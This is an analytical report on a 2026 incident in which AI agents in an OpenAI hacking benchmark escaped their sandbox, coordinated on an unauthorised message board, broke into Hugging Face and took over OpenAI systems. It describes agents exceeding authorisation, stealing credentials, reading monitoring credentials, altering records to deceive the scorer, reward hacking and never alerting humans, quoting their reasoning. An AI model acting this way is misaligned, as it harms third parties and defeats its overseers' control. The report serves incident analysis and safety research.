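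Hugging Face also brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement agencies, which it did not name. The FBI declined to comment when Forlini asked about the case in late July.

Hugging Face recommended, as a precaution, that users replace their access tokens and check their accounts for recent activity. The advice was well founded, since agents had been using tokens that belonged to ordinary users. Replacing a token makes any copy useless, including copies its owner has published by accident. Users also needed to check their accounts because replacing a token does not undo anything an intruder has already done with it.

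### What Hugging Face did not know on 16 July

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face described the attacker's methods but could not say who was responsible. It thought the agents were using software built for security research, which was close to the truth. It suggested they ran on either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions. In fact, OpenAI was running its own models with the filters off.

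Hugging Face also gave no motive. It compared the case to the "agentic attacker" that security experts had been predicting, and did not mention a benchmark. As of 16 July, it had not identified which company was running the agents from the more than 17,000 recovered events. By 27 July, after OpenAI had come forward, Hugging Face had concluded that the entire intrusion was an attempt to cheat on a test.

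## How OpenAI missed the early signs and then traced the attack to its own models

OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble three times before the agents attacked Hugging Face. Each time they saw only part of what was happening, and the leaders who handled the July outage did not know what colleagues had seen earlier.

| Date (2026) | Who noticed | What they found | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
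| Around 26 May | An internal team | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | No known action |
| 27 June | On-call staff, after an alert | Agents in an ExploitGym test using the package server as a message board and a route into the network | Let the test continue |
| 5 July | Incident responders, after an alert | A takeover of the package server with administrator rights | Rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July |

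### The warnings of May and June

OpenAI does not name the team that made the first sighting or say what the team did about it. The sighting came at about the time agents first got out through the package server, while other agents were using strangers' tokens on Hugging Face. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) adds that agents were looking for flaws in the site itself in May, almost two months before they broke in. It isn't clear whether the team knew about any of the activity on Hugging Face.

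The alert of 27 June concerned a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones other computers will accept. Intruders often do this before an attack. The responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and worked out how the agents were using the package server, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. They may have thought that scanning a network was normal in a hacking test. But the agents were supposed to work alone, so it was not normal for them to have a message board.

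The responders also appear to have missed the most serious problem, which was that agents had become administrators of the package server the evening before. OpenAI first mentions evidence of this on 5 July, when staff were trying to get the server running again. By then the agents had held those rights for almost nine days.

### The decision to resume testing

On 5 July the responders treated the takeover as a break-in, kept the server's storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or how important the agents' communication was. But on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen an agent using it in May.

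This failure to pass on information probably mattered more than the decision of 27 June. Stopping that test might have prevented the outage, but OpenAI could have started another with the same weaknesses. If the leaders had known in July that agents had been reaching the internet since May, they would have had a strong reason to cut the package server's outside connection before testing resumed.

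OpenAI's technical report of 26 August says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its plain-language summary of the same day says they "should have". The stronger wording is justified, because by 5 July staff had seen the message board, the forbidden internet access and the takeover.

Some of this had reached the press in July. In a Reuters report carried by Calcalist, three people familiar with the matter said an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's restrictions. One of them also said monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. Reuters could not establish whether either claim was connected to the attack.

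OpenAI's technical report largely explains the notes, since agents were sharing such instructions on the message board by 26 June. The claim about disconnected monitoring is still unexplained, and OpenAI's timeline has no matching event.

### Eleven and a half days without an alert

OpenAI lists no security alert of its own between 5 July and 12:03 UTC on 19 July. The length of the delay depends on when you start counting.

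| Starting point (UTC) | Time until the alert |
|---|---|
| Agents first reach the internet through the package server, 26 May, 18:24 | 53 days 18 hours |
| First outside connection after the rebuild, 8 July, 00:06 | 11 days 12 hours |
| A Hugging Face server first discloses credentials, 11 July, 04:38 | 8 days 7 hours |
| Last recorded action against Hugging Face, 13 July, 14:14 | 5 days 22 hours |

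The attack on Hugging Face was therefore over almost six days before OpenAI's systems raised the alarm. An early report in The Decoder said that OpenAI took at least a week to realise its models were responsible. The figure came from Reuters, which counted from an attempted escape on 9 July to Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July. OpenAI has since said that the escape happened on 8 July and that it discovered its models' connection to the attack on 20 July, more than twelve days later.

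People familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI often ran many tests at once, making it hard for employees to watch them all, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. Forlini reports that OpenAI president Greg Brockman told reporters in July that models are now so capable "in so many dimensions" that people can lose track of any one of them.

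OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors, programs that look for signs of misconduct in the models' reasoning. They covered many of its training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. If the company counts from the first disclosure of credentials, the page would have come before the agents found the 14 leaked tokens.

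That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation with the incident in mind. An alert also helps only if staff act on it, and on 27 June they let the test continue.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, criticised the omission, telling Fortune (2026) that companies like OpenAI could analyse their agents' logs and that this "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring". The agents wrote openly about their plans, so their reasoning contained plenty for an automated monitor to find. There was too much for people to read, but OpenAI was already using automated monitors elsewhere.

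### The takeover inside OpenAI

Attacks on OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert of 19 July. The company says these attacks did not contribute to the intrusion at Hugging Face. They continued after the intrusion, and without them OpenAI might have taken even longer to notice it.

Agents stole the package server's signing key on 13 July and left it on the server with a program for forging tokens, where other agents could read both without logging in. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found the key and the program and used them to become administrators again. They could forge new credentials whenever they needed them, so removing a single account would not have kept them out.

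These agents ran on a third model, which OpenAI also kept for internal use. It came from the same family as Astra, the company's next major model, but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. The two models that had attacked Hugging Face were therefore not the only ones to take over OpenAI's systems. However, the third model had the earlier agents' tools, so the episode does not show that it could have done the same on its own.

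OpenAI's security tool noticed that accounts belonging to the package server were making unusual requests to the systems that control identities and access. It was shortly after five o'clock on a Sunday morning in California. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC, more than five and a half hours after the alert. The agents made some of their largest gains in between:

- At 14:43, they were using stolen cloud credentials to read 956 stored secrets.
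- By 15:59, they had broken out of the package server's container and taken full control of the machine beneath it.
- At 16:48, an agent created another administrator account on the package server.
- By 17:00, an agent had taken over the connections to a live test target, which other agents were also using.

The agents also gained administrator access to the cluster that supported OpenAI's sandboxes. They created entry points in the company's cloud that may have exposed a small part of its internal infrastructure to the public internet. They adapted a published attack on a known Linux flaw to break out of the container, whereas their escape to the internet on 8 July had required a zero-day.

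Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that the 956 secrets included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Someone with such credentials might be able to interfere with the system meant to catch them. OpenAI reports that the agents read these credentials but does not say they used them.

Three minutes before responders began shutting down the runs, an agent captured a CyberGym flag by exploiting a vulnerable program. OpenAI's timeline describes this as solving the challenge as intended.

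OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or the operation of its products. There is little outside evidence about the events of 19 July, because METR's investigation did not cover the attack on OpenAI's infrastructure or the company's response.

### How the two investigations met

OpenAI had already contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, to ask as a customer whether its own data had been affected. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. When the alert came two days later, OpenAI's responders still saw no connection with Hugging Face.

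OpenAI's security staff found the connection to Hugging Face while investigating the theft of the signing key. They examined a file the agents had put on Organization 1, the software-sharing service, and it led them to the customer account the agents had been using there. They found Hugging Face credentials among the files from that account, and on 20 July they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials.

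Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to its own intrusion. This suggested that both companies were investigating the same attack but did not prove it, since more than one intruder can hold the same stolen credential. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had also turned up the network name of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account. Together, these matches made coincidence very unlikely.

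### Who found out first

OpenAI discovered the agents' activity in its own network, but it needed Hugging Face's reply to connect that activity to the attack. Its first announcement, on 21 July, gave its own staff much of the credit. Directly after describing how a model had broken into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI wrote that its "security team discovered this anomalous activity internally", so a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had discovered the attack on Hugging Face. However, the announcement also says that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack on its systems before the two teams spoke.

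OpenAI confirmed this order of events in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company did not realise its test was connected to the breach until it contacted Hugging Face about the exposed credentials.

No news organisation or official source has confirmed some commentators' claim that the FBI phoned OpenAI on 18 or 19 July and told it what its agents had done. *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026) reports only that Hugging Face had already told the FBI about the attack when OpenAI made contact on 20 July. Fox Business reports the same and adds that the FBI declined to comment. The claim probably began as a misreading of these reports that turned Hugging Face's contact with the FBI into a call from the FBI to OpenAI.

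The dates of 18 and 19 July probably come from the same coverage. Nolan, citing Reuters, writes that OpenAI's staff found evidence in system logs over that weekend. This fits the alert on Sunday 19 July, although OpenAI mentions no discovery on the Saturday. Fox Business dates the discovery as early as 16 July, but Reuters says only that it came after Hugging Face's blog post of that day. OpenAI told Reuters that the news agency's report contained several inaccuracies but did not say what they were.

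Reuters' sources, who included Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf, also said the two companies first communicated on 20 July. This appears to contradict OpenAI's statement that it made an enquiry three days earlier. Both accounts could be true if the sources meant the first contact between the people investigating the attack, and the earlier enquiry went through customer support.

Delangue wrote after OpenAI's announcement that Hugging Face had suspected a frontier lab, a developer of the most advanced AI models, because the attack was so sophisticated. Hugging Face's evidence also contained the name of OpenAI's server, but neither company has said when Hugging Face noticed the name or understood what it meant. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports that Hugging Face learned only in the week of the announcement that OpenAI was responsible.

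### Containment

Early on 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six groups of programs that agents had started on the cluster. They also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled the storage areas used for messages and blocked the routes agents had used to gain control. Later that day, OpenAI made it impossible to start ExploitGym.

OpenAI also closed the weak points that its repair of 5 and 6 July had left open. At first, it cut off all outgoing network connections from the research sandboxes. It also blocked the agents' access to the package server and later removed the server from that environment. It required each run to use its own small virtual machine, which separates the run from the host more strongly than an ordinary container does. It reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, along with its database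 and storage.

These measures stopped the test, but OpenAI still had to find every copy of the models. This took until the end of the month:

- By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work using the research model's family, and OpenAI locked the model weights, the files that contain what a model has learned.
- On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it.
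- On 29 July, it shut down another version from the same family, which staff had overlooked because it was little used.

OpenAI announced on 28 July that it had deactivated the research model and restricted access to it. That may have been true of the model itself, but a closely related model was still running. OpenAI moved the saved versions of models in that family into restricted storage, deleted the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

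### The joint investigation and CrowdStrike

Hugging Face knew what the intruders had done on its servers, while OpenAI had the agents' reasoning and messages and the records of its own package server. Delangue wrote that the companies had worked closely together for 24 hours and that he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. OpenAI contributed to the technical timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July. It also admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme.

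ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Delangue met OpenAI's executives and asked them to release details of the attack for others in the industry to study. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences against such attacks. He told Fortune that he had personally requested the agents' records, with sensitive parts removed.

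The security company CrowdStrike joined OpenAI's response early. It checked OpenAI's main findings and advised on changes to OpenAI's technology and procedures.

OpenAI's technical report describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts hired to assist OpenAI's outside lawyers. Companies often hire investigators through lawyers after a break-in, partly because this can help keep the investigators' work confidential if someone sues. CrowdStrike's involvement makes serious technical errors in OpenAI's account less likely, but the public has only OpenAI's description of what CrowdStrike checked.

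## Why the agents did it

When OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, it wrote that its models had broken into Hugging Face to "obtain test solutions directly" from the company's production database. METR concluded instead, based on the agents' reasoning and messages, that the agents on the message board already had a way to work out the flags, and that most of those that joined the attack were mainly looking for clues about the scorer.

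### Answers or clues about the scorer

Within an hour of the first message on the main July board, an agent suggested that ExploitGym calculated its flags with a formula found in the benchmark's public material. Another agent later extracted the real flag from its own target and found that it matched the calculated one. From then on, agents could calculate the flag for any task.

The agents held back these flags because they expected the scorer to reject them, a reasonable guess given the warning in their instructions. After reaching the internet, some agents also read the paper and code describing the published benchmark's check, but they could not see that OpenAI had left that check out.

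OpenAI calls this metagaming, which means reasoning about how a test is scored in order to get the best result. In its plain-language summary of 26 August, OpenAI concedes that most of the agents already had the correct flag. Many had found it days earlier and kept attacking Hugging Face because they expected a check that did not exist.

METR had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack on the morning of 11 July, during the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could have several reasons.

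| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining credentials or infrastructure for general use | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

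Almost every agent was interested in the scorer, but most also hoped to find solutions or records. Sol classified the main reason as the scorer for about 60% of agents and as solutions or records for about 30%. These categories overlap, because an agent could want another agent's record for its solution or for what it revealed about the scoring. METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

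METR's account is still better supported than OpenAI's July explanation. Many agents were already confident that their task was impossible, so they had little reason to expect a genuine solution at Hugging Face. OpenAI's explanation fits a substantial minority of the agents but leaves out the most common motive. OpenAI has not entirely dropped it, since its technical report, published on the same day as the summary, still describes agents that "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online".

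Some agents had only a vague idea of what they might find. JAN183411, the first agent to run a command on Hugging Face's servers, thought that other agents' logs "could have novel exploration" even if all their attempts had failed. The successor to PHASEONE10841 hoped that Hugging Face's machines might be running the ExploitGym targets, which would let the group replace them with easier ones. It asked other agents to look for a connection. They found none, and it apparently lost interest in the attack.

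The mistaken belief about the scorer probably turned ordinary cheating into an attack on another company. An agent that knew the scorer checked only the flag could have submitted the calculated one, which would still have been cheating, but it would have had little reason to break into Hugging Face. The warning in the instructions, which was meant to keep agents to the specified flaw, gave those that had already decided to cheat a reason to look for a more elaborate way to do it.

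### Tasks with no honest way to pass

The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22% of the benchmark's 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, according to OpenAI's technical report.

The average share was about 0.47% per unsolved task (93% ÷ 198) and 0.01% per solved task (7% ÷ 700), so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one.

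METR explains how an impossible task could lead an agent to the message board. The agent finds that the specified flaw is useless and looks for ways to cheat. Since its task concerns a flaw in existing software, it often thinks of downloading a different version of the program or looking online for instructions. To do either, it goes to the package server, where it can find messages from other agents. An agent with a solvable task may submit its answer and stop before it gets that far.

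But an impossible task was not enough to make an agent join the others. If OpenAI spread the tasks evenly among its tens of thousands of agents, more than 4,000 agents had one of the 198 unsolved tasks, yet only about 1,200 agents used the board. METR's main set of transcripts covers only agents linked to the board, so it cannot show why the rest did not join.

### Long runs and large budgets

The agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. OpenAI found that the more text an agent produced while thinking about a task, the more likely it was to take part in the message board. Agents that produced very large amounts of this text drove most of the incident.

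This pattern has two plausible explanations. An agent that works for days has more chances to come across the board, even if its attitude to the rules never changes. It may also run out of legitimate ideas and turn to riskier ones. OpenAI emphasises the second explanation, writing that some agents pursued "increasingly risky and out-of-bounds strategies" as they used more effort.

The published figures fit both explanations. They also don't separate the effect of a large budget from the effect of a hard task, which gives an agent a reason to use its whole budget. Comparing agents given the same task but different budgets would show how much the budget alone mattered.

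### What training rewarded

OpenAI also looked for the origins of the behaviour in the models' training and found cases where agents had earned rewards by cheating. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It was allowed to send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the results with its own version's.

The agent found a flaw in this arrangement that gave it access to the original, which it copied into its answer. It briefly questioned whether this was allowed, writing "We exfiltrated package, but allowed? We just need solve. Fine." The training process gave the copied answer a high reward.

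OpenAI does not describe this task as impossible. The agent had a legitimate but laborious way to work on it and cheated anyway. This suggests that impossible tasks encourage reward hacking, but that models can also learn it from tasks that can be done.

OpenAI reviewed the chains of thought from the training runs behind the research model and found that cheating had become more common as training went on, as had probing for weaknesses. Most of the cheating was much simpler than the library case, for example finding an answer on a public website or in a program's version history.

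OpenAI gives two reasons why it is hard to train this behaviour away. An unexpected shortcut is sometimes what a user wants, so developers cannot punish every shortcut. Training also involves so many tasks that some will be faulty, and a faulty task may reward an agent for getting around the problem. *Glimpses of superintelligence*, a LessWrong post about OpenAI's talk on the incident, warns that agents can learn dangerous behaviour in such conditions and spread it quickly. It suggests that several organisations should observe large training runs.

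The evidence that training contributed is good but incomplete. Agents had earned rewards for probing and cheating before the July tests, and both had become more common. But OpenAI's graph of the increase in probing covers only part of one training run. OpenAI has not reported training a comparable model without the faulty rewards to see whether it would behave differently.

### Cooperation outside the approved tool

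The research model was trained with the official collaboration tool, and OpenAI believes it applied what it learned to situations the training was not meant to cover. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool found other ways to communicate.

Agents often began exchanging messages after one left a note on a shared system, either as a reminder to itself or to test what the system would accept. Another agent found the note, concluded that it was not alone and replied in the same place. OpenAI gives an invented example in which an agent shares its answer to question 12 of a test and asks for the answer to question 19.

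Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. By July, the research model had therefore had practice at cheating and at exchanging information through channels that OpenAI had not approved.

Agents also adopted goals from one another. One agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but hesitated, writing, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although no person had approved anything.

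Such instructions explain only part of the attack. Of the 100 agents whose reasons METR examined, 25 joined at least partly because of an assignment or a division of labour, and most of those 25 also had reasons connected with their own task.

### What the agents understood

METR checked between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs that the agents understood they were doing something unintended, and found that they often said so openly. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no case in which an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test.

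The agents in METR's small sample could tell solving the test apart from robbing a third party. One wrote that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This evidence contradicts a common explanation of the incident, found in a commentary published by the Cloud Security Alliance, that the two "were the same instruction" once OpenAI had removed the guardrails.

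A few agents refused. One saw that others were running commands on Hugging Face's servers and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." OpenAI reports that some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

Other agents held back from some actions but continued the attack. One realised that a stolen credential would let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and decided not to, but it kept using its stolen access. Another had found e-mail credentials on the hijacked application at Modal. It considered writing to the owner of a restricted dataset and asked the board to approve or veto the idea.

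The agent that vetoed the e-mail, 38148c, had also found the leaked tokens and uploaded the first malicious dataset. It objected that the e-mail would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person into giving access. The agents had evidently learned some rules about dealing with people, but they applied those rules much less strictly to other people's computers. METR found that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did.

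### Telling people and deceiving the scorer

METR searched all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered telling a person. None of them told anyone. One wrote that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Another recognised a serious security breach at Hugging Face and wrote, "We can notify? No user." It did not look for another way to reach someone.

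Some agents reported problems on the message board instead. One saw a private key in a log and urgently asked the other agents to contain the leak. The danger was real, but the group it alerted had probably caused the leak.

Most of the agents show no sign of having considered whether to inform a human. *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore overstates the evidence when it argues that the agents chose loyalty to one another over loyalty to humans and "unanimously decided against informing a human". The agents' silence is still a serious failure, because an agent that recognises an attack as unauthorised and never thinks of reporting it gives its developers no warning.

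Some agents altered their own records to deceive the scorer. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, though every case it identified was a small and obvious test. The agents said they were trying to make a calculated flag look legitimately obtained. They often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face, but rarely about how to hide from people.

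OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the alterations METR found in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's graders and monitors may use other records, but neither report explains the difference.

The agents do not seem to have tampered with their chains of thought. METR searched for agents that planned to mislead the scorer this way and found none. It isn't sure why, since a scorer with the full transcript could have read their reasoning too. The agents may never have learned to hide anything in their chains of thought, because OpenAI tries not to reward or punish what models write there.

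This makes the chains of thought the best available evidence of the agents' aims, although a model may not write down everything that influences its actions. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar objects to popular accounts that call the agents "giddy with excitement" and prefers the dry style of an accident report. The objection is fair, because saying that an agent wanted something is a convenient way to describe what it wrote and did, and does not settle whether it felt anything.

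### A rare coincidence or a general tendency

OpenAI's technical report attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely the impossible tasks, the models' persistence over long periods and the messages that drew agents away from their original goal. Critics argue that these circumstances revealed a tendency the models already had.

Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, argues in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong* that AI models will pursue a goal by any available means unless their developers explicitly train them not to. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* rejects attempts to play down the case as anything other than "a misaligned AI going rogue", where "misaligned" means acting against its developers' intentions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*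 that better infrastructure will not be enough, and that developers have to fix the training process but do not know how.

Haldar disagrees and calls the incident more a systems problem than an alignment problem. The package server's weaknesses explain how the agents got out, and a better-isolated test might have stopped them, but those weaknesses don't explain why agents attacked a company they knew was outside their task. The agents that refused to join in had found the same message board.

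Several earlier cases support the critics. The agent that attacked the package server on 8 May had an impossible task, but it acted four days before any agent left a message there. The agent that copied the software library did not need an impossible task or help from others. The July attackers also ran on two different models. Each of these cases lacks at least one part of OpenAI's explanation, so agents did not need the full combination to break rules.

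Models from other developers cheat too. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks and found that all of them tried to cheat, at rates between 8% and 14%. These results show that the tendency is common, but looking up an answer is much less serious than breaking into a company, so they are weak evidence of how many of those models would have joined the attack on Hugging Face.

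Counting incidents can also mislead, because it groups different kinds of mistakes together. OpenAI describes hacking tests run by an outside company, Irregular, in which a configuration mistake gave models internet access after they had been told they had none. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. A model that attacks a real site, mistaking it for a simulated one, has made a different kind of mistake from an agent that writes that it has no permission and continues.

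OpenAI's explanation also has some support. Most of its ExploitGym agents never used the message board, even though many probably had an impossible task. On 28 July, the company reported that its review had found no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face intrusion. In its later experiments, OpenAI's standard product setup sharply reduced attacks on outside systems, which suggests that the models' behaviour depends heavily on their instructions.

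The two sides disagree less than the phrase "rare and unexpected" suggests. In the same report, OpenAI acknowledges that reward hacking occurs in all current frontier models and that its training had reinforced it. The evidence suggests that the agents were already willing to cheat and to use systems without permission, and that the unusual circumstances turned this willingness into an attack by hundreds of them. OpenAI's explanation therefore explains the size of the attack better than it explains the agents' willingness.

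OpenAI could test this more directly by running the research model again in a secure simulation and removing one factor at a time, for example by giving it only solvable tasks, a small budget or no contact with other agents. If attacks on outside systems almost disappeared whenever one factor was missing, that would support the idea of a rare combination of factors. If agents kept trying, even with less success, the results would favor the critics.

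A second experiment could compare the model with a similar one that was not rewarded for probing and cheating, to measure how much training contributed. OpenAI could also publish how often agents attempt unauthorised access in ordinary work, including tasks unrelated to hacking. Outsiders know about the worst cases, but they need those rates to judge how unusual such cases are.

METR could not run any of these tests, but OpenAI has kept the research model's weights, so the experiments are still possible.

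## What the incident showed about ability and danger

How dangerous a model is depends on its willingness to misuse its abilities as well as on the abilities themselves. The attack on Hugging Face therefore raised two separate questions about OpenAI's models: whether they could do more than experts had expected, and whether they were more willing to use that skill against others without permission. The evidence on ability is better because several organisations had measured it before July.

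### What the benchmarks had already shown

The day after OpenAI named its models, the research group Epoch AI published *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), which argues that the details of the intrusion would have been hard to predict but that the models' ability to carry it out was no surprise. In tests, leading models had already found unknown flaws in real software, written attacks that exploited them, and combined several attacks to get deeper into a system.

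Epoch AI drew on four sets of tests besides ExploitGym. In one of them, ExploitBench, a model tries to build an attack that a malicious website could use to take over a visitor's browser. One of Anthropic's Mythos models built an attack more reliable than the best earlier human attempt.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes one range, The Last Ones, as a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, and estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. In May, AISI reported that a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed this range in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. According to Epoch AI, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a simulated company network by July.

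The testing company Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes FrontierCyber, a benchmark of ordinary software and hardware products with no planted flaws. Sol found several zero-days, some in widely used software and mobile devices, but it solved only 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones.

A modest success rate is less reassuring when many agents are trying. If each attempt has a 15% chance of success, 20 independent attempts have a 96% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.85²⁰). Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model that lacks a necessary skill will fail every time. But the agents in July had a message board, so one agent's success was enough for all of them.

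Epoch AI's argument is convincing for the separate steps of the attack but weaker for the attack as a whole, because in July the public did not know that about 700 agents had taken part. The benchmarks score a model's own attempts, and none of the results Epoch AI cited showed whether hundreds of separate runs would find each other and divide the work. Epoch AI's figures also describe Sol and Anthropic's models, not OpenAI's research model.

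Expectations also depended on how recent the evidence was. Epoch AI combines several hacking benchmarks into one index, on which the Mythos models and Sol scored far above the earlier trend. Someone extrapolating from 2025 would have been surprised in July, but the results from the spring onwards gave much less reason for surprise.

### Whether the attack was "Critical"

OpenAI rated Sol's hacking ability High, one level below Critical. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if, without human help, it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

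Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* (2026) reports that, after the attack, some AI safety experts thought OpenAI's models had passed the Critical threshold. They had a good argument, because the agents devised a long attack on a real company without being asked to. It is less clear that Hugging Face counts as a well-protected target, given its over-privileged account and the failure to page staff. The attack is also stronger evidence about the research model's rating than about Sol's.

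OpenAI later wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, its next major model, which had taken no part in the attack.

### The results of December

The clearest evidence that models' ability has grown since July came on 1 December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, in every completed run without human help. The range has stronger defences than The Last Ones, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in.

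| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These figures come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), which adds that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the range with the security company SpecterOps. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

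Irregular had measured a similar rise. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's success rates on FrontierCyber were 63% for easy challenges, 30% for medium and 39% for hard. Neither Astra nor Sol solved a challenge in the top category, Elite.

Sol never solved Zero Energy, although it had taken part in a successful attack on a real company. The two results are consistent because, in the attack, its agents had relied mostly on what others had found.

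### How a test range differs from a defended company

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) warns against concluding that anyone with the public version of the model could now break into a real company. AISI had switched off its safeguards against hacking, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

The most important difference is that no security team was watching the simulated network. In a real company, each failed attempt may set off an alarm, and staff can then lock accounts, disconnect machines and replace stolen credentials. In the range, a model could make many mistakes without consequences. AISI also noted, when it described its ranges in July, before Zero Energy, that they lacked defensive software and had no penalty for setting off alerts.

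However, an alarm protects a company only if someone responds to it. The agents could run commands at Hugging Face for 46 hours, and for most of that time they were almost as unhindered as a model in a simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy was about a third of those 46 hours. The December result is therefore a realistic warning for a company where nobody monitors the systems at weekends, but it does not measure how the model would do against staff who respond within an hour.

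### Willingness does not simply follow ability

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that more capable models did not try to cheat more often. This suggests that hacking benchmark scores alone are not a reliable measure of danger. AISI thinks the differences in cheating rates depend largely on how developers train their models. It adds that the same rate of cheating can do more harm as models become more capable.

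AISI's *Incident Report* describes a serious case in AISI's own tests. In ten of 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and Sol took two. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code.

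AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not have to escape from anything. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, as with the impossible tasks in ExploitGym. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. The case shows that such behaviour does not depend on OpenAI's training or its package server. The behaviour was far from universal, since AISI found no such actions in the other 112 runs.

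Later evidence on models' willingness to attack is not reassuring. AISI reported on 28 September that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder tampers with software that others will install.

### Cotra's "more than 50% of the way"

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, made the most widely quoted statement about the danger. Shortly after METR's report came out, she wrote on Substack that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was giving her own view, not METR's. Platformer quoted the line, as did Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in his newsletter, *Import AI 471* (Clark, 2026).

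Cotra's figure describes a position on an imagined line, not a probability. At one end are the cases of reward hacking known six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit a test to make it pass. At the other end is a takeover that begins with agents gaining control of the AI company. She placed the July incident past the middle because of the number of agents, their cooperation, the scope and duration of their plans, and their attempts to deceive the scorer.

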